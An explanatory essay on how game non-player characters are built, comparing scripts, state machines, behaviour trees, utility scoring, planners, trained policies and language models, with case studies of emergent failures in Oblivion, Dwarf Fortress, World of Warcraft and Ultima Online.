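# AI-based game characters: why they are hard to make safe, reliable and believable at scale

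## What an AI-based game character is and what is asked of it

A non-player character, or NPC, is a game character controlled by software rather than by a player. The term comes from tabletop role-playing games, where the person running the session speaks for everybody the players meet. *Large Language Models and Games*, by Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, lists pets, allies, enemies, merchants, quest givers and bystanders among the roles NPCs fill in video games. For most of video game history, writers and designers fixed these characters' behaviour in advance, including the routes they walked and the lines they spoke. With an AI-based character, software selects or generates at least part of the behaviour while the game runs.

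Studios have used some of the methods for decades, but machine learning stayed rare for a long time. In *What is Game AI?* (2013), Dill wrote that very few games had used it for their core AI. In *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (2020), an interview study with seventeen people who build game characters, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann named one released game with creatures trained by machine learning, *Source of Madness*. Characters that run on language models came after 2022. In *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), Mian, Bradbury and colleagues found 42 studies of them solid enough to analyse.

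A market town in a fantasy role-playing game might have a guard and a shopkeeper. The guard walks a beat between the gate and the market square, questions strangers and arrests thieves. It carries a spear, a horn for calling other guards and the key to the gate. The designer has forbidden it to strike anyone who has not drawn a weapon, to leave the town or to part with the key, which a later quest depends on. The shopkeeper sells bread, rope and lamp oil from a stall and keeps fifty coins in a cash box. It may haggle a price down by a tenth, turn a customer away or shout for the guard, but it may not give goods away or sell anything that is not on the stall. A studio could script both of these small parts in an afternoon, but it is harder to make the characters cope with whatever a player does.

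### The loop a character runs

Both characters run the same loop of perceiving, deciding and acting. The program first reads the world state, the game's record of what is true, including positions, possessions, relationships and quest progress. It picks out what the character could plausibly know, then chooses an action. The game engine, the software that moves bodies and enforces the rules, carries out the action and updates the world state, and the loop starts again.

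Say a player takes a loaf without paying. The world state now records the loaf in the player's bag and no new coins in the cash box. On the guard's next pass through the loop, the perception code checks whether the player is near enough to see and whether a wall blocks the view. If the guard can see the player, the code adds "theft seen" to the guard's facts, the decision step picks "chase", and the engine moves the guard a step forward. By the following pass, the player has turned a corner, so the facts have changed.

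Developers often skip the filtering in the first step. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, point out that computer-controlled players typically receive data about objects directly, without simulated sight or hearing. In the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*, this revealed that they were not human, since they often collected items they were not looking at. A guard built this way would know about a theft behind a closed door.

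How often the character repeats the loop also matters. Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, contrasts two extremes. A classical AI system senses, builds a complete plan and carries it out, and senses again only when the plan ends or something interrupts it. A reactive system has a set of small behaviours, each tied to conditions, and switches between them as the conditions change. A classical guard therefore runs to where the thief used to be, while a reactive guard keeps up with the thief but may have no behaviour for when the thief is out of sight.

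### One guard, built four ways

Suppose the fleeing thief tips a cart across the lane. The guard's next action depends on how its developers built the decision step.

In scripted behaviour, a designer fixes a character's actions in advance. For example, a designer might script a guard to shout, run down the lane and make an arrest at the gate after a theft in the square. The script has no line about a cart, so if one is in the way, the guard runs into it and keeps running. But anyone can read the script and know everything the guard will ever do.

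A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present world state to a goal. The designer supplies the goal, such as "thief in custody", and a stock of possible actions with their conditions and effects. With the lane blocked, the planner might send the guard past the tannery, or have him blow his horn so that a colleague shuts the gate. The behaviour is non-scripted because the software puts the sequence together during play. Mian and colleagues use "scripted" more broadly, to include planners and behaviour trees (branching lists of conditions and actions), because designers author all the parts. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing guards, since a planner can combine well-understood parts into behaviour its designer didn't foresee, such as taking a short cut that leaves the town gate open.

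The guard can also run on a policy, which is a trained rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the character perceives to an action. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, developers write a scoring rule rather than the policy itself. The rule might give ten points for a thief in custody, subtract five for knocking over a bystander, and subtract a little for every second that passes. At first the network acts more or less at random. The training program runs the scene repeatedly and adjusts the numbers inside the network to make actions that led to higher total scores more likely. After perhaps millions of steps, the guard may slip round the cart gracefully, but developers can't find the reason in any line of code. A designer who dislikes the result can change only the scoring rule or the training conditions. One designer whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed described this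 routine of setting a goal for the behaviour, training, looking at the result, tweaking the parameters and training again.

A language model is a neural network that generates text from a prompt. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To control the guard, the game assembles a prompt. In the most common design that Mian and colleagues found, used in 24 of their 42 studies, one model receives the character's persona, the recent conversation, a summary of the world state and a set of rules, and returns a line of speech or a description of an action. The guard might then shout something fitting about the cart and head for the tannery. It might also call to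 a colleague at the east gate, even though the town has only one gate. A plausible but false statement like this is called a hallucination. Models are prone to this when their only information about the town is the summary in the prompt.

The guard can handle more situations as we move from the script to the language model, but its designer can foresee less of what it will do. Controllability is how far a designer or player can steer or limit a character. Dill sees a tension between controllability and reactivity, the capacity to respond to the moment, but he does not think they exclude each other, because a designer can shape how a reactive character weighs a situation, though the designer must then think through every consequence of a change. Mateas is more critical of characters whose behaviour emerges from low-level mechanisms. He argues that their designers can only make educated guesses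 about the mechanism and then run it to see what happens. Control also depends on tools. One designer interviewed by Jacob and colleagues had little control even with hand-built behaviour trees, because engineers had locked most of the logic inside blocks that designers could not open.

### What the character is for

Gallotta and colleagues write that a non-player character's goal is never to win, which sets it apart from a chess program. For Dill, the only purpose of game AI is to let developers create a compelling experience, and the right technique is whichever does that best. Wetzel and Anderson, in *What You See Is Not What You Get*, observe that developers are drawn to building the opponent that wins most, which doesn't suit players who want to have fun. The same goes for trained characters. *DeepCrawl* (2020), a prototype dungeon game whose enemies learned by reinforcement learning,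 aimed for behaviour that was natural and challenging without being superhuman.

Dill's best example is the original *Warcraft*, a strategy game from 1994. Its computer opponent waited a set time, then made soldiers appear just beyond the player's sight instead of building an army. It kept adding soldiers until the player's defences were about to fail, then stopped, and the player defeated those that remained and won. Beginners and experts alike got a desperate battle and a narrow victory.

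People disagree about whether that is fair. A game AI lecture at the University of Michigan included a flat rule against it from the developer Lars Lidén. Under this rule, characters should not know where enemies or supplies are without seeing them, because players notice and feel wronged. Dill would cheat whenever it improves the experience, but not otherwise. He reports that *Kohan 2*, a later strategy game, occasionally used hidden information to steer its computer player towards something valuable. He says no reviewer noticed, and that some of the cleverness they praised was a side effect of the cheating. But he concedes that the *Warcraft* trick works only on players who do not know about it, and that players now compare notes online. Lidén's rule therefore seems the safer default for a guard that thousands of people will meet.

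### Safe, reliable and believable

A character is *safe* if it does not harm players or other people and stays within the limits its developer set. The guard would be unsafe if it thrust its spear at an unarmed visitor or insulted the person playing. A character is *reliable* if it does what the game needs in every situation players create, and fails harmlessly when it cannot. The guard has to get past the cart, or at least give up the chase in a way that leaves the game playable.

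An NPC is *believable* if it seems to players to have its own consistent aims, knowledge and feelings. It need not be clever or lifelike in every detail. Mateas warns that the word has nothing to do with telling the truth and does not mean realistic, since Bugs Bunny is believable. The term comes from the arts of character, and the research group he belonged to drew a list of requirements from the writings of animators and dramatists. The list includes personality, emotion, drives that persist when nobody is interacting with the character, change over time and social relationships. *Formalising Believability and Building Believable* gives several definitions, including the impression of a being with its own beliefs and desires, and the illusion that a human is at the controls. The second suits a bot, a program that stands in for a human player, but it suits the guard badly because nobody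 playing the game supposes that a person is controlling it.

The three demands conflict with one another. A guard that never errs, reacts instantly and throws its spear with perfect aim is reliable in a narrow sense, but plainly a machine. Świechowski and Ślęzak report that flawless aim and unlimited reaction speed are among the surest signs of a bot. They add that taking this precision away often makes the character too incompetent to be believable. Copying people does not always work either. Humans change their minds all the time, but Dill notes that when a game character does so, it looks like a fault in the program. The makers of *Creatures*, a game about raising artificial animals, put a puzzled icon over a creature's head at such moments to show that the change was deliberate.

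Speech brings the sharpest conflict. An editor can read all forty lines of a scripted guard before release, but cannot read everything the guard might say if a language model writes its speech. Mian and colleagues count this among the barriers to commercial use, because studios need content that stays the same between review and release, and a model's wording can shift with small changes in the prompt even with random sampling switched off. They cite *Toward Dynamic NPC*, a study in which short personality prompts left some situations uncovered and the model filled the gaps with unintended violence. But a player who passes the gate every evening soon hears all forty scripted lines, and Lee (2009), in *The Effect of RPG Newness, Rating, and Character Evilness*, remarks that players soon notice how limited such characters are. Of the 42 studies that Mian and colleagues analysed, 23 list the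 tension between control and unplanned behaviour as an open problem.

### Why games are a hard setting

People misuse many products by accident, but games also attract people who do it on purpose because they enjoy it. In *Hearts, Clubs, Diamonds, Spades*, Bartle sorted the players of early text-based online worlds by what they enjoyed. His "explorers" try increasingly strange actions in out-of-the-way places to find bugs and learn how the game works internally. He gives the example of a player who has established that carrying uranium causes radiation sickness, that putting it in a bag does not help, and that dropping the bag, waiting twenty seconds and picking it up again does. Such a player will try to sell a shopkeeper character rope that it already owns. Bartle's "killers" enjoy causing other players distress, and will use a guard character that arrests people to do it.

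The parts of the game world affect one another, which gives these players many things to try. Several developers whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed had seen characters behave foolishly in scenes they weren't designed for. One studio put a huge boss monster on a map built for small creatures. Players hid where it could not reach them, and it stood still. The developers had to add special instructions that made it back away and lure the player out. Developers must also test each such fix, and *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (2025) describes the burden of making sure that characters behave predictably across many scenarios.

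All this has to happen at once, on modest machines. If a guard takes five seconds to react, the thief gets away. Designers usually want a reply in under a second, but in the studies collected by Mian and colleagues that measured delay, large models running on remote servers took about 2.6 to 15 seconds. Those measurements come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and few of the studies measured delay. A character that runs on the player's own computer or console avoids the trip to a server. But as Świechowski and Ślęzak point out, it has to share the processor with the graphics and everything else in the game, and every other character in the town has to do the same.

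## Choosing how the character decides: rules, scores and plans

Developers have four well-established ways to build a character's decision step without any training: the finite-state machine, the behaviour tree, the utility system and the planner. A person writes the parts of each by hand. The methods differ in how much the designer lets the software choose, and in where a developer has to look when the character does something stupid.

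### State machines

A finite-state machine is a set of states, such as "patrol", "chase" and "arrest" for a guard, with transitions between them. The character is always in exactly one state. The designer writes what the guard does in each state and which conditions move it to another. The guard goes from patrol to chase when it sees a theft, and from chase to arrest when the thief is within two metres. It returns to patrol from chase when it has lost sight of the thief for ten seconds, and from arrest when the thief is in custody. On each pass through the loop, the software checks only the transitions that lead out of the current state and takes the first whose condition holds.

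Faults usually come from a missing transition. Suppose the thief climbs onto a low roof and stays there in full view. The guard can't get within two metres and hasn't lost sight of the thief, so it stands below the roof forever. The cause is easy to find, because a developer can display the guard's current state over its head, see that it is "chase", and check that neither of the two ways out of that state applies.

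The tutorial *Utility-based AI for Games* argues that transitions can determine whether a state machine works, however carefully its author builds the states. If every state may need a transition to every other, *n* states need up to *n*(*n* − 1) transitions, which is 6 for three states, 90 for ten and 380 for twenty. This growth is quadratic, not exponential as Dill calls it, but it still creates a lot of work because somebody has to write and test each transition. According to Grand Text Auto (2008), any change to a large state machine risks producing unexpected results.

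In Monolith Productions' 2002 spy shooter *No One Lives Forever 2*, each character had several goals that competed for control, each with its own smaller state machine. Orkin (2006) recalls in *Three States and a Plan* that over two years these machines became so bloated that they put the project's stability at risk. The game had unfit policemen who stopped for breath during a chase, so the chase machine that all characters shared needed a branch to check for breathlessness. Late in development, the team wanted characters to turn on the light when they entered a dark room, and the programmers had to revisit every goal's machine. The goals also shared no information. Only the "work" goal recorded that a character was sitting at a desk, so when the player shot an office worker, he finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and then fell to the floor.

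### Behaviour trees

In a behaviour tree, as *Behavior Trees* defines it, the branches decide which of their children to run, and the leaves check conditions or carry out actions. The guard's top branch might be a list in order of priority:

1. If badly hurt, run to the guardhouse.
2. If a thief is within reach, make an arrest.
3. If a thief is in sight, give chase.
4. If there was a noise nearby, go and look.
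5. Otherwise, patrol.

The software starts at the top of the list on every pass and runs the first entry whose condition holds. If a thief runs past a guard who is investigating a noise, the guard will give chase, even though nobody wrote a transition from the fourth entry to the third. Five entries need four conditions and a default, while a state machine with five states might need twenty transitions.

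The best-known account of the method is *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (2005) by Damian Isla, an AI programmer on the 2004 shooter *Halo 2*. Isla reports that the game's core tree held about 50 behaviours and that priority lists were by far the most common kind of branch. Some priorities changed with the situation. A soldier should normally keep fighting rather than climb into a nearby vehicle, unless the player is in that vehicle. Isla handled such exceptions with an "impulse", an extra entry with its own condition that points to a behaviour elsewhere in the tree. An impulse that tested whether the player was in a vehicle went above "fight", while the ordinary "enter vehicle" behaviour stayed below it, so anyone reading the list could see both the rule and the exception.

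*Halo 2* handled sudden events differently. Some creatures flee when their leader dies, but checking for a dead leader thirty times a second would be wasteful. Instead, the death added a temporary "flee" entry to the tree for a second or two. Isla chose this over making the creature run at once because he wanted higher entries to keep their priority, so that a creature already on its way to the player's vehicle would not turn round.

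When a behaviour tree goes wrong, the cause is often the order of its entries. If a designer puts "noise" above "thief in sight", the guard will abandon a thief in plain view to investigate a dropped crate. A developer can find the mistake by logging which conditions were true and which entry was chosen on each pass through the tree. The log shows that the noise entry was chosen when the guard turned away, and swapping the two entries fixes the problem. A condition that is always true by mistake is worse, because nothing below it ever runs.

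### Utility systems

A tree chooses actions by checking yes-or-no conditions. If "badly hurt" means health below 30 per cent, the guard keeps fighting at 31 per cent and runs at 29. GDC Vault's summary of the developer talk *Improving AI Decision Modeling Through Utility Theory* warns that an abrupt switch from yes to no often produces equally abrupt behaviour.

A utility system instead gives each possible action a score. Dill, Pursel and colleagues, who built characters for military training, describe three steps in *Design Patterns for the Configuration of Utility-Based AI* (2012): list the options, calculate how attractive each one is at that moment, and choose one based on the results. The designer writes the formulas, and the software uses them to choose the action.

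The tutorial *Utility systems* recommends converting every factor to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplying the factors together. For the guard, let health run from 0 to 1, let noise run from 0 (silence) to 1 (a crash), and let distance be the number of metres to the source of the noise. The designer might then write:

- nearness = 1 − distance ÷ 40, with a minimum of 0
- patrol = 0.3
- investigate = noise × nearness × health
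- flee = (1 − health) × nearness

| Situation | Distance | Health | Noise | Patrol | Investigate | Flee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud crash, guard unhurt | 10 m | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.300 | **0.600** | 0.000 |
| Loud crash, guard badly hurt | 10 m | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.300 | 0.180 | **0.525** |
| Shutter banging in the wind | 10 m | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.300 | **0.315** | 0.000 |
| The same shutter, a moment later | 10 m | 1.0 | 0.38 | **0.300** | 0.285 | 0.000 |

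The first two rows give sensible results, but the last two show a common fault. As the wind rises and falls, the noise wavers between 0.38 and 0.42, and on every pass the guard switches between investigating and patrolling. It keeps turning towards the shutter and back without getting anywhere. Isla calls this dithering, and *Utility systems* calls it chattering.

The usual fix is to add a small bonus to the score of whatever the character is already doing. With a bonus of 0.05, a guard that is investigating scores 0.335 when the noise drops to 0.38, which still beats the 0.3 for patrolling. If the guard stays where it is, it stops investigating only when the noise falls below about 0.33. For a guard already on patrol, the bonus raises the patrol score to 0.35, so it doesn't investigate the shutter until the noise passes about 0.47. Between those two noise levels, the guard continues its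 current action.

The bonus works less well when an action changes its own score. Suppose a guard with health 0.4 has a patrol route that leads back towards the danger. Without a bonus, it flees at 19 metres, feels safe at 21, resumes its patrol and flees again. With the bonus, it still paces back and forth, but between roughly 17 and 23 metres. Dill and colleagues call their stronger remedy Commit. If fleeing normally has a priority of 12, it rises to 14 once the character starts to run, and stays there until the character has got away or something more urgent comes up. They use another pattern, Inertia, for actions that a character should abandon more readily. An action that began with a priority of 10 keeps a priority of 7 after its original cause has gone, so it continues unless something more important happens.

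Isla considered scores for *Halo 2* and decided against them for most choices. He writes that tuning the numbers is feasible with two or three options but almost impossible with twenty or more if the designer wants a precise order of priorities. Dill and colleagues address this kind of problem with shared conventions. In their system, ordinary actions have a rank near 0, urgent ones near 10, and immediate ones 20 or more. A rank of 1,000,000 is for reactions beyond the character's control, such as falling when a bullet hits it. The software discards everything below the highest available rank before it compares finer scores. This amounts to a priority list with scoring inside each level, so the two approaches are more similar than they sound. Scores are most useful where the degree of something matters. For example, Dill and colleagues let the urgency of reloading rise with the cube of the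 share of ammunition spent, so for a magazine of 28 rounds it is 0.125 when half are left, about 0.42 with seven left and 0.8 with two.

A fault in a utility system can appear far from its cause. *Utility systems* gives the example of an intern who converts a game's temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Hot food drops from 160 to 71, its score falls by more than half, and characters begin to starve although nobody has changed the eating code. Scores can also be skewed when factors are multiplied, because actions with more factors tend to score lower. Two factors of 0.8 give 0.64, while five give about 0.33. To trace such faults, a developer needs a log of every factor for every option, since the winning score alone doesn't show why the other options lost.

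### Planning

With goal-oriented action planning, or GOAP, the guard might go past the tannery when a cart blocks the lane. Orkin and his colleagues at Monolith built their version for *F.E.A.R.*, a shooter released in 2005, and modelled it on STRIPS, a problem solver developed at Stanford in 1970. The designer writes the goals and gives each action preconditions, effects and a cost. The software then looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that achieves the goal.

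Suppose the shopkeeper is hungry and has sold its last loaf, but the baker at the next stall has plenty. The shopkeeper has three relevant actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat bread | Has bread | Not hungry | 1 |
| Buy bread | Next to the baker's stall, has coins | Has bread | 3 |
| Steal bread | Next to the baker's stall | Has bread | 2 |

The planner can work backwards from the goal, "not hungry". Only eating has that effect, and eating requires bread. Buying and stealing both supply bread, and the preconditions for both are already met. Buying and eating costs 4, while stealing and eating costs 3, so the shopkeeper steals a loaf. The planner worked correctly, but the costs did not account for honesty. If the designer adds a penalty of 5 for theft, stealing and eating costs 8, and the shopkeeper buys the bread instead.

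A penalty discourages theft but does not rule it out. Suppose the shopkeeper has no coins to hand, and fetching some from home adds 6 to the honest plan's total. That total is now 10, against 8 for theft, so the planner, which picks the lowest total, chooses theft again. To prevent this in every case, the designer must remove "steal" from the shopkeeper's list of actions. Designers face the same choice between penalizing an action and removing it whenever characters pursue goals of their own, as the townspeople of *Oblivion* do under its Radiant AI system.

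*F.E.A.R.* relied heavily on separate action lists for different characters. Orkin describes giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier walks its beat and shoots. The assassin sticks to a wall, then jumps down and attacks with its fists. The rat has no action that could kill anyone, so the planner finds no plan for that goal and the rat keeps patrolling. Late in development, the team created a flying drone by combining a ghost's movement actions with a soldier's weapon actions. Fixing the light switches that had caused trouble in the earlier game would have taken one new action, "turn on lights", and one new precondition for walking. The change would have applied to every plan that involved walking. A mistake would spread just as easily. For example, a burglar with the same walking action would turn on the lights in a house it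 was robbing.

Orkin's planner searched with A*, a method games already used to look for the shortest route between places on a map. In a planner, possible world states replace the places, and actions are the steps between them. To keep the search small, *F.E.A.R.* represented the world as a short, fixed-size list with room for only one target and one weapon, which other code chose. The program looked for a safe escape route only when an action depended on one, because finding routes is slow.

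Plans can also fail halfway through. In Orkin's example, a soldier tries to come through a door while the player holds it shut. The soldier's code records that the door won't open, and the planner searches again for a new plan, which is to kick the door. When that fails too, the soldier goes through the window under the next plan.

A planning fault produces either a sensible plan for something nobody wanted or no plan at all. To find the cause, the developer prints the goal, the world state at the start of the search and the cost of each plan found. For the stolen loaf, the printed costs of 3 and 4 explain the choice. If the expected plan is missing, one of its preconditions must have been false. Faults are harder to trace when the world state contains a false entry, such as a gate recorded as shut after another character has opened it. The plan is then correct for the recorded state but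 not for the actual game, and the developer has to find out which part of the program last wrote to that entry.

### What the soldiers planned and what the studio staged

A designer diary for *F.E.A.R.* on GameSpot promised enemies that would flank the player, support each other with covering fire and work together much like a good multiplayer team. After release, Orkin gave a more modest account, in which the planner chose actions only for individual soldiers. The team hand-wrote a separate layer that grouped nearby soldiers into squads and could give them four simple orders: get to cover while one soldier keeps shooting, advance from cover to cover, move in single file, or search rooms in pairs. A soldier could put its own goals ahead of these orders, for instance by running from a grenade.

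Soldiers therefore did coordinate covering fire, but they only appeared to flank the player. Orkin writes that the game had no complex squad behaviours. When the player made a soldier's cover useless, the squad layer sent the soldier to the nearest known cover. If a wall stood in between, the soldier might take a back route and come out at the player's side, which looked to the player like a flanking manoeuvre.

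The spoken lines strengthened the impression. The code picked them after the squad layer had decided what the soldiers would do, so the soldiers seemed to obey spoken orders. One player on an internet forum marvelled that they "actually DO what they're told". The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements, although the game had no means of sending any. The player soon ran into more enemies anyway and assumed that these were the reinforcements. A soldier that stayed put under fire shouted that it had nowhere to go, which gave the player an understandable reason for its failure to move.

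Dill calls such short lines "barks" and explains that they exist for the player's benefit, since the characters communicate through messages in the code. The *F.E.A.R.* team attached lines to the code by hand, with a lot of trial and error, and had to watch for mistakes such as a soldier asking for the status of a colleague whose limbs an explosion had just torn off. Orkin saw first-hand how the system worked, but his evidence for its effect on players comes from comments after release rather than an experiment. Coordination between characters can also be real. CryEngine's *Coordinating Agents with Behavior Trees* describes trees that include group behaviour, so that when players become separated, two enemies pin them down with fire while two others rush them.

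### Why studios still write behaviour by hand

With all four methods, developers can look up the transition, condition, score or plan behind each choice the guard makes. Dill considers this essential because nobody gets a character right at the first attempt. Developers test it, fix the worst problem and test again, and each fix may cause a subtler problem elsewhere. The simpler the method, the more of these side effects a developer can foresee.

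Hand-written behaviour is also repeatable. The guard makes the same choice whenever the world state and random numbers are the same, so a tester can reproduce a fault and confirm that a change has fixed it. Some studios also want players to notice the repetition. Dill cites *World of Warcraft*, whose makers chose heavily scripted enemies to give players a carefully crafted and highly predictable experience.

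Designers can also overrule the character. In *Halo 2* they did this with "styles", which are lists of permitted and forbidden behaviours. A defensive style ruled out charging and searching, and a noncombatant style allowed only idling and retreat. A careless style could forbid everything and leave the character with nothing to do, so Bungie, the studio, had its designers choose from a small library approved by the lead designer and the AI programmer. In a utility system, Dill and colleagues veto an action by multiplying its score by zero. The score for the market guard's "strike" action could be multiplied by a factor that is zero unless the other person has drawn a weapon. Without a drawn weapon, the guard would not strike, however much noise or danger there was. In a planner, the drawn weapon would be a precondition for striking. These guarantees depend on an accurate world state, but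 a developer can check each one by reading one line.

AI programmers rarely use one architecture in isolation, as Dill, Rabin and Schwab observe in *AI Architecture Mashups*. Even the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* ran on a state machine underneath the planner. It had only three states: going somewhere, playing an animation, and using an object, which was a variety of playing an animation. A behaviour tree can likewise carry out commands from a language model.

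This approach takes a great deal of authoring. Ten yes-or-no facts about the town, such as whether it is night, whether it is raining or whether the gate is shut, combine into 1,024 situations, and the guard will handle well only those that somebody thought about or that a general rule happens to cover. The settings also have to be maintained. Isla calculated that three settings for each of about 115 behaviours, across 30 types of character, came to 10,350 values. His team reduced the work by letting characters inherit settings. A white "elite", one of the game's alien soldiers, is tougher than a red one and fights more aggressively, so its file contained only the settings for toughness and fighting, and it inherited the rest from the red elite.

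Players also learn characters' patterns. Dill and colleagues criticise scripts and state machines as rigid, predictable and unsuitable for repeated use, but players can learn to predict planners too. In *Video games and the current state of AI*, a TechRepublic writer describes working out where the soldiers of *F.E.A.R.* would split up to flank him, and using those places to fight half the squad at a time. He enjoyed it, and some designers want players to find such openings. *Bungie On Eight Years Of Halo AI* (Kumar, 2008) reports a lecture in which Isla praised territorial enemies whose "smart mistakes" give the player opportunities.

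A guard that players meet every evening for months is harder to make believable than an enemy they fight for a few minutes. Choosing at random among the best-scoring actions makes the guard less predictable. Dill and colleagues also suggest blocking each gesture and line of dialogue for about twenty seconds after use to prevent immediate repetition, but neither measure gives the guard anything new to do or say.

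## Letting characters pursue goals in a simulated world

A character with its own needs has more to do. The game keeps a number for each need, such as hunger or greed, raises it as time passes, and gives the character a goal when the number gets high enough. A planner or a utility system then picks the actions. The day's events follow from what the characters want and can reach, so nobody writes them in advance.

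Creatures in early versions of *Ultima Online*, a 1997 online role-playing game, worked roughly this way. *UO's resource system, part 2* describes the rules that Koster, the game's lead designer, devised for them. A hungry creature wandered as far as it had to for food. Once fed, it went home, or searched for a home if it had none. Then it looked for things it liked and either carried them back or stayed near them. Beggars liked gold, so they followed rich players through the streets. Animals also grew stronger with experience, as players did, so a rabbit that kept escaping from players could become strong enough to kill a pack of wolves. Koster saw this happen in early tests.

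The killer rabbits are an example of an *unintended interaction*, an outcome that nobody designed, produced by rules that each work as designed.

### From a stolen loaf to a dead shopkeeper

Suppose the market town has 50 characters and 200 objects they can use. That makes 10,000 pairs of a character and an object, and a tester who spent one minute on each would need about 167 hours. Two of these interactions in a row can combine in 100 million ways, which would take 190 years to test at the same pace. If one character takes an object, a second sees it and a third steps in, there are about 23.5 million possible combinations of the three characters and the object. Most combinations are harmless, and many never occur because the characters never meet, but testers can't tell in advance which ones matter.

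Suppose the shopkeeper is hungry and out of coins, so that stealing bread costs its planner less than buying it. The rest follows from ordinary rules:

| What happens | The rule behind it |
|---|---|
| The shopkeeper takes a loaf from the baker's stall | A hungry character gets food by the cheapest plan |
| The baker shouts for the guard | A witness reports a theft |
| The guard corners the shopkeeper | Guards arrest thieves |
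| The shopkeeper draws a bread knife | A cornered character defends itself |
| The guard strikes, and the shopkeeper dies | A guard may strike anyone who has drawn a weapon |

Each rule is sensible and would pass a test on its own, and the guard obeys the ban on striking unarmed people. But the shopkeeper was supposed to give the player a map, and the player, who was across town during the fight, now can't continue the quest.

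In UESPWiki's *Oblivion Fan Interview III* (2006), staff at the studio Bethesda told fans that guards and other characters in their next game would stop to examine dead bodies, which could draw a crowd. In the market town, that crowd might include the guard who should be at the gate.

### What went wrong in *Oblivion*

That game was *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a 2006 role-playing game. Bethesda's Radiant AI system gave the characters goals, such as eating in a certain place at a certain time, and let them find their own way to achieve those goals.

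GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes Emil Pagliarulo, one of the game's designers, on the best-documented accident. One quest involved a merchant who sold skooma, an addictive drug in the game. During testing, the merchant was dead when the player reached him. Characters from the local skooma den craved the drug and had none, so they killed him for his supply. Pagliarulo said the team had to tone down the characters because their behaviour sometimes broke quests.

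Other stories have weaker support. The Escapist also tells of a character who had to rake leaves, had no rake, and murdered somebody to get one. The same rules could have produced this, but the magazine presents it only as one of several "other tales", while it quotes Pagliarulo telling the skooma story. In FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an “enormous” investment* (2025), Bruce Nesmith, the lead designer of the sequel *Skyrim*, tells a milder story from his own experience. While he was talking to a character in *Oblivion*, a guard ran past the door, chasing a deer and shouting "You can't get away with that!"

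Players disagree about how much of this survived in the released game. GamesBeat's critic played for more than 200 hours and could readily recall only one odd incident, a fight to the death between two archers in a forest. Bacon_, who is known for funny clips of the game, sees far more odd behaviour. In PC Gamer's *After hearing the king of funny Elder Scrolls clips*, he says this behaviour makes sense as one system reacting to another, and that viewers can usually pinpoint the cause. Both accounts can be true, since people who make clips look for the strangest moments.

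### The cats of *Dwarf Fortress*

In *Dwarf Fortress*, the player runs a colony of dwarves in a detailed simulated world. In December 2015, after an update added taverns, *Cats dying for no reason* (FortunaDraken, 2015) reported that two cats had died covered in vomit. The player had confined one of them to a food store with no drink in it.

Tarn Adams, the game's designer and programmer, later explained the cause in PC Gamer's *How cats get drunk in Dwarf Fortress*. Dwarves spilled drinks in the taverns, and cats walked across the wet floor. About eight years earlier, Adams had written code that let creatures track blood around, and this code now put alcohol on the cats' paws. He had also made cats swallow some of what they lick off, as real cats do, so they swallowed alcohol when they cleaned themselves. The game calculated the alcohol's effect from the dose and the animal's size, but it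 counted each cleaning as a whole mug.

Players worked out much of this within four days of the report. One suggested that the cats were licking off spilled drink, and another found that the game's data for the cleaning action included swallowing. Adams cut the dose the next day. He left the other steps unchanged, so a cat could still walk through beer and lick it off, but it no longer died.

The game still produces accidents of this kind. According to PC Gamer's *The return of Baby Driver*, an update that overhauled sieges brought back an old fault in which babies steered the mothers carrying them until dwarves died of thirst. *Dwarf Fortress kicks off another year of bonkers patch notes* (2026) reports that the first patch of 2026 stopped mothers from seeking "ghostly babies". Dwarf Fortress Wiki's *v50 Steam/Premium information for editors* offers a crude remedy for another fault, advising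 players not to appoint any tavern keepers because they serve customers until the customers drink themselves to death.

### The plague in *World of Warcraft*

An effect that passes from one character to another can cause an accident even if none of the characters has goals. In September 2005, Blizzard added a dungeon to its online game *World of Warcraft*. The dungeon's final enemy infected players with Corrupted Blood, which drained their health and spread to anyone nearby. Blizzard intended the infection to stay inside the dungeon.

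Some players had pets that they could dismiss and summon again. In PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague*, two Blizzard engineers explain that when a player dismissed an infected pet, the game saved its infection too. When the player summoned the pet again in a city, no code checked whether the infection belonged there, and the infection spread to everyone nearby. One player in a crowded city was enough to start an outbreak, but Geoff Goodman, who designed the dungeon's major fights, says in GamesRadar+'s *There was just a panic* that he had not thought much of the first reports because a player had to work hard to trigger the bug.

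NPCs caught the infection too, and Icy Veins recounts that they kept passing it on because they could not die. Some players deliberately carried it to other cities, while others stood at the entrance to one city and cured people. Blizzard noticed the outbreak almost immediately but took days to find the cause. Its engineers then had to choose between checking every pet on every server and adding a check each time a player summoned one. After server restarts and a series of patches, they solved the problem by making pets immune, nearly a month after the outbreak began.

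### Why *Ultima Online* ran out of sheep

Koster's creatures were supposed to form an ecology. Rabbits ate grass, wolves ate rabbits, and if players killed too many rabbits, the wolves would hunt deer instead. A dragon that could no longer find deer might then attack a village, which would give the players an adventure that nobody had written.

It never worked at scale. The usual explanation is that players killed everything. Ultima Codex's *Pimps and Dragons* (2014) quotes Starr Long, the game's associate producer, saying players killed the animals faster than the game could replace them. In *Free Markets and Ecosystem Simulation* (2004), Tauber heard a similar account from someone he calls Richard, apparently Richard Garriott, the creator of the *Ultima* series.

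Koster, in *Did players destroy the UO ecology?*, disputes this. Every sheep and shirt in the game was made of resources from a fixed store. Killing a sheep did no lasting harm if its wool eventually returned to the store. But players who wanted to become better tailors made huge numbers of shirts and kept them. The store ran out of wool, so the game could not create more sheep.

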